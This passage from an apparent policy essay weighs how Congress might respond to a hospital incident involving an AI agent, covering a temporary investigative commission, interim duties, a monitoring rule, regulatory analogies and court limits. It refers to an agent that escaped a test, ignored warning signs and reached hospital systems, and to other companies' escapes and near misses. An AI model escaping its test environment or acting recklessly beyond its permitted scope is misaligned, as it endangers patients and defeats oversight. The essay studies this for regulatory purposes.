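If the hospital incident happened before Congress had created a permanent board, a temporary commission would have to investigate. Its questions should be specific enough to test the competing explanations:

1. What did the agent do, in what order, and what information did it have at each step?
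2. Which safeguards failed, and would any available alternative have stopped the agent?
3. How often have other companies had similar escapes or near misses?
4. What would each remedy cost, who would pay and what evidence is there that it works?
5. What do the investigators still disagree about, and what evidence would settle it?

The commission should have subpoena power and a separate budget for technical experts. It should publish early findings after about four months and a full report after a year. Companies used delays to use up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's time, so any delay a company causes should extend this commission's deadline by the same amount. House members who formed an AI caucus in November 2026 plan to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief legislators after incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security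 concerns*). Such briefings would be faster than a commission but would depend on what the developers chose to reveal.

Congress could immediately enact duties that would be useful under every serious explanation of the incident, rather than waiting a year. Disconnecting the test would have protected the hospitals whether the main cause was the contractor's mistake, the old software or the agent's recklessness. Keeping records and reporting incidents would help investigators in all three cases. Congress could provide subpoena power and money for the investigation at the same time.

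The value of Halyard 3 depends much more on the explanation for the incident. A monitor might catch an agent that ignored warning signs, but it would do little to protect a hospital whose weak passwords a human criminal could exploit next. A permanent monitoring rule, a new liability system and a final threshold should therefore wait for evidence.

Coffee would object that by then the public may have lost interest and the industry may be able to block the rest. To reduce this danger, the first law can authorize the agency to write the technical rules and require it to propose them by a deadline. Legislators then do not need a second policy window, although opponents could still pressure the agency.

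### Where the comparisons break down

Rules for reactors and ports are imperfect guides to rules for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, many of them about weapons. Critics of such comparisons say that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, is harder to detect, involves more private developers and changes faster, and that experts disagree more about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can help even when the two technologies aren't closely similar, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. Drafters therefore have good reason to study past mandates, but not to copy them.

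AI may change much faster than an agency can redraft its rule, which is a serious problem. The NRC took almost four years to revise its hydrogen rule after the first petition, and AI developers may release several generations of models in that time. Some numbers can adjust automatically, as the percentage triggers for stock trading do. For example, the rule could cover every AI agent that scored within 20 percent of the best one on the agency's hacking test. But it would then always cover at least one agent, even if all agents became harmless, and it would stop covering an old but dangerous agent as soon as a much higher-scoring one appeared. The rule would still need a fixed minimum score.

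Results are also harder to measure than share prices. An escape is a single event that someone can count, but Gomez and colleagues describe harms with no clear beginning, such as the possible psychological effects of chatbots. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for unusual changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud. That could work if companies agreed on definitions, but a rise would not show that chatbots were the cause.

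The causes of an incident may stay in dispute for years, as they did after the 1987 crash, but a trading halt did not depend on knowing why people were selling. The temporary ban on connected tests has the same advantage, whereas a rule about how companies train their models would rest on a particular theory of why the agent behaved as it did.

American courts may limit what Congress can leave to an agency. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. The redraft therefore gives the agency explicit power to change particular numbers, within limits and for a stated purpose. It should also state which parts survive if a court strikes one down. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act lacks such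 a provision, so a court could strike down the federal transparency duties but leave in place the section that overrides state laws on the same subject.

The same post says that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended protections against dismissal for agency officials. If so, a president could remove the members of an AI investigation board even if Congress meant them to be independent. A statute can still protect the board's records and require it to investigate and publish its reports, which would make interference easier to see.

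Dickinson and Frazier prefer ordinary lawsuits to a new statute. The hospitals could sue Northgate for negligence, and the court could apply familiar ideas of reasonable care without having to define an AI agent. The lawsuit might also bring out facts that no legislator thought to ask for. This is a good argument against writing Halyard 3 into law, and the hospitals should be able to sue in any case. But companies can settle lawsuits in private, and people rarely have a reason to sue over a near miss.
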